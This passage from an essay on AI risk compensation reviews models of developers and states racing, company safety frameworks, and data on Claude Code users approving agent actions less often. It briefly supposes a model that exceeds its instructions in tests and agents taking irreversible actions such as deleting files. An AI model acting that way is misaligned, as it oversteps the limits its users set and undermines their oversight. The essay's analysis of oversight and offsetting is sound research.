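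How many more steps the firms take depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose that every step is equally risky and that a firm's percentage gain from scaling doesn't depend on how advanced its rival is. If doubling the technology halves the percentage gain from another step, halving the risk per step leads the firms to take twice as many steps, so *k* is 1. If doubling the technology cuts that gain to a quarter, they take only 41% more steps, and *k* is 0.5. If doubling the technology cuts the gain only to 63%, *k* is 1.5, and halving the risk per step increases total risk.

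*Notes on risk compensation* reaches a pessimistic conclusion even for a developer with no rivals. In its model, the developer benefits from greater capability *C* only if no catastrophe happens. Each extra unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion, and safety work *S* makes that proportion smaller. Let *v* be how much better life without the new AI is than a catastrophe. The developer then chooses the capability that maximises

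(*v* + *C*) × *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>,

where the second factor is the chance of survival. The best choice is *C* = *S* − *v*, or no new capability at all if *S* is less than *v*.

The table works this out for a *v* of 1, assuming that the developer gains nothing from capability above 3.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if capability had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
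| 1 | 0 | 0% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 12% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% | 6% |

Early safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because it leads the developer to build something it would not otherwise have built. Once capability reaches its useful limit, more safety work reduces the danger. The essay compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight.

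The result depends on how the developer values life without the new AI. If it considers that just as bad as a catastrophe, *v* is zero and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63% until capability reaches its limit, however much safety work anyone does. If it considers life without the AI worse than a catastrophe, safety work always lowers the chance of catastrophe.

A commenter on the essay objected that safety gains can lead developers to give up only the restraint they already show. If companies are already building as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response, so safety work makes their systems safer. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could change once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks. On this view, the danger of offsetting would be greatest once companies had begun to take the risks seriously.

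### How competition changes the result

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its level of precaution. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also feel some enmity *e*, which ranges from 0 if they don't mind a rival winning to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

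When nobody knows how capable any team is, the risk of disaster for *n* teams is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams. Letting two fully hostile teams learn their capabilities raises their risk from 50% to 67%, since a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, cuts more corners.

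The model doesn't include safety discoveries, but we can add one that reduces the risk from any given lack of precautions by a fixed percentage. The table shows the new equilibrium for two fully hostile teams that don't know their capabilities, with *μ* still at 1.

| Cut in risk from the discovery | Precaution chosen | Risk of disaster | Risk if precautions had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
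| 20% | 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 0 | 25% | 12.5% |

A team keeps dropping precautions until the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning. The 20% discovery makes dropping each further precaution 20% less dangerous, so the teams continue until winning is worth 20% less to them. That happens when the chance that the winner's AI succeeds has fallen from 50% to 40%. Larger discoveries start to help only after the teams have no precautions left to drop, and in this example a discovery has to reduce risk by more than half to make anyone safer.

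A discovery that reduces how much precautions slow teams down works much better. Halving the slowdown would have the same effect as doubling *μ*, and these two teams would take full precautions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes work of this kind, which aims to improve the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model, such work is less likely to backfire than work that makes reckless designs somewhat less dangerous.

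Robert Trager and colleagues have built a model that includes safety discoveries. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies in this model can increase their systems' performance by accepting less safety. A discovery makes a system safer at the same level of performance, but competition pushes companies to use the improvement to gain performance instead, which can erase the whole safety benefit.

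The outcome depends on whether companies have reached a performance boundary, where further improvement is too expensive. At the boundary, a safety discovery reduces risk unless it also encourages researchers to find ways to extend the boundary. Small discoveries are therefore most useful when companies are already reckless, and may achieve nothing when companies are fairly careful. Similarly, PrEP reduced HIV risk most for men who had rarely used condoms.

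Modeling Cooperation thinks a discovery is very unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In Trager and colleagues' model, total risk rises only if the discovery helps at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins. The calculation for the two hostile teams rests on assumptions of this kind, so its figures of 60% and 67% show that a safety gain could backfire, but not that it is likely to. A partial or full offset requires less restrictive assumptions.

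Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. The firms race if the risk is low, keep pace with safety research if it is high, and could do either at intermediate levels.

Suppose that a year in which both firms race raises each one's profits by about 10%, that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and that the firms face a constant yearly risk of disaster while they are ahead of it. The firms then do better if both race than if both keep pace with safety research, provided the yearly risk is below about 5%. A safety gain that cuts this risk from 8% to 4% could therefore lead them to race when they would otherwise have kept pace at no risk, and they would then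 have a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. But if they would have raced anyway, the same gain lowers the ten-year risk from 55% to 33%.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If it advanced at 80% of the firms' top speed, they would do better to keep pace with it at any risk above 2% a year. Capability would then grow faster without adding risk, so even a strong response to safety progress need not offset the gains in safety. However, the model assumes that both firms know exactly how far safety research has advanced. Firms that overestimated its progress would get ahead of it while believing they were keeping pace.

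UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms compete. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too. A company that promised not to use a safety gain to speed up might therefore reduce the pressure on others to do so.

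### What companies have said and done

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards before they train or release more dangerous systems. These frameworks are meant to allow such systems once the safeguards are strong enough. An increase in deployment after a safeguard improves may therefore mean that the policy is working as intended.

Whether the policy also preserves the benefit depends on the standard it sets. If a company releases more capability whenever its estimated total risk falls below a fixed limit, the risk will return to that limit after every safety gain, much as Wilde thought it did for drivers. Unlike a driver's target, the company's limit would be written down, so outsiders could check whether it had changed. A company that lowered its limit as its techniques improved could still release more capability while keeping part of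 the benefit.

Company leaders have said they would like to move more slowly under some conditions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Amodei called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

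If companies slow down because safety research is behind, they will presumably speed up when it catches up. Amodei's proposal therefore implies that developers would deliberately respond to safety gains, though they would not necessarily offset them. Slowing down would also weaken the objection that developers aren't holding back and so have no restraint to relax when safety improves. The more they slow down out of concern for safety, the more room they will have to speed up later.

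Companies' actual release decisions are hard to interpret because nobody sees what a company would have done without the safety improvement. Suppose a company shelves a model that exceeds its instructions in tests, fixes the problem, and releases the improved version. Suppose also that the original would have caused ten serious incidents a year and the improved version causes two. The fix prevents eight incidents a year if the company would eventually have released the original anyway, but adds two a year if it would have kept the original on the shelf.

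A restricted release is just as ambiguous, because without the safeguards the company might have given the system to everyone or to nobody. A company may loosen its safety policy because its safeguards have improved, because a rival is catching up, or because it no longer believes the old rule was useful. The company's own explanation is some evidence, but the company has an interest in giving the most reassuring one.

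### Users who stop checking their agents

People who use AI can also compensate by checking its work less. The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software. By default, users must approve each action the agent takes, but they can turn on a setting that approves every action automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

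Users would be showing risk compensation if they stopped approving actions because the agent made fewer dangerous mistakes. Suppose manual approval catches every harmful action and the agent becomes half as likely to attempt one in any session. If the share of sessions without approval then doubled from 20% to 40%, the number of uncaught harmful actions per session would stay the same.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving each step and instead monitored the agent, stepping in when something went wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, though they can interrupt too late to stop the agent from deleting a file. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder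 work, so that it needed more correction.

We also cannot tell how much of the change came from users feeling safer. Some users probably disliked the default setting from the start and took time to change it. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than those who gave up after 20, which would be a selection effect. The study sorts sessions by how experienced the user was, but a better test would follow the same users before and after an improvement in safety.

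The longest turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, provide a little evidence on how quickly users respond to safer models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases. If users had responded promptly to each model's improved safety, we might expect jumps at the releases. The rise would be smoother if users came to trust the models gradually, but also if they were trying more ambitious tasks.

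Anthropic also examined actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so this gap could exist even if nobody had become less worried. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to make these classifications, however, and could not see every safeguard its customers used.

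Total harm also depends on how much people use agents. In a later study, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than doubled since late 2025. Most of that growth probably reflects more useful tools, so it isn't necessarily risk compensation, but it could still increase total harm even if agents make fewer mistakes per task.

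### Would an alignment breakthrough loosen restraint between states?

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. Suppose the United States and China both hold back partly because they fear losing control of their own systems. If both came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that researchers had solved alignment, they would lose that reason for caution.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, supports this claim only when rivals are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. In such cases, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer.

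The risk of catastrophe may not be restraining AI developers now. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who race however large the shared catastrophe could be, because the advantage of coming first is so great. If developers behave this way, a safety breakthrough would not make them less cautious, and making each system safer would reduce the danger.

States would also still have reasons for restraint after an alignment breakthrough. Some proposals for cooperation between the United States and China rely on each side's ability to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. The threat of such attacks would remain after a breakthrough and might grow, since a government could reasonably fear an AI that reliably obeys its rival. Alignment research does not protect against deliberate attack, much as PrEP does not protect against gonorrhoea.

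The worst case may be a safety breakthrough that only one side has. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work), its rivals become more likely to race too. A government that sped up because it trusted a new safety technique could push a rival into speeding up without it. The rival would resemble the undiagnosed men in the British simulation, who took more risks without being treated. Sharing the technique would reduce this danger, although both sides might then use it to go faster.

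### How to measure offsetting

Independent counts of AI incidents would help if they also recorded the amount of use. If a safeguard halves the incidents per million agent sessions while the number of sessions doubles, the company can truthfully report that each session is twice as safe, but the public will suffer as much harm as before. The counts would also need a consistent method of detection, because better monitoring can reveal more incidents even if no more are occurring, just as frequent testing finds more chlamydia among PrEP users.

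To find out whether developers respond to a safeguard, researchers could compare deployment decisions before and after it becomes available. They would look at how capable the released systems are, who can use them, how long testing lasts and what the agents may do without permission. Competition and falling costs also affect these decisions, so a simple comparison would not isolate the safeguard's effect. Researchers would learn more if companies recorded in advance what they would release if the safeguard worked and what they would release if it failed. An outside auditor could keep these records and later compare them with what each company did. A company might still misreport its plans, but it would have to do so before knowing whether the safeguard worked.

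If a safeguard leads a developer to take more risks, the effect can show up in harms the safeguard doesn't cover, even when the risk it targets falls. Suppose a company develops a reliable way to stop its models helping people make biological weapons, and then gives many more people access to its most capable model. Biological misuse might fall while fraud and hacking rise. If fraud and hacking rise more after the safeguard is introduced than they do at companies without it, wider deployment is a likely reason.

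Experiments are easier to run with users than with companies. A developer could give a safeguard to randomly chosen customers first, tell them about it, and compare how often they let agents act without approval with how often other customers do. To isolate the effect of feeling safer, it could give every customer the safeguard but at first tell only a randomly chosen group, much as researchers in Malawi randomised information about circumcision. Neither experiment would show how the developer itself responds to having the safeguard.

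Researchers would need to track the effects of a safety gain for years. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that increases in capability and deployment may offset the gain only after a delay, so an early fall in accidents can be misleading. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, accident figures would come too late, so researchers would have to rely on near misses and on records of what companies chose to build.
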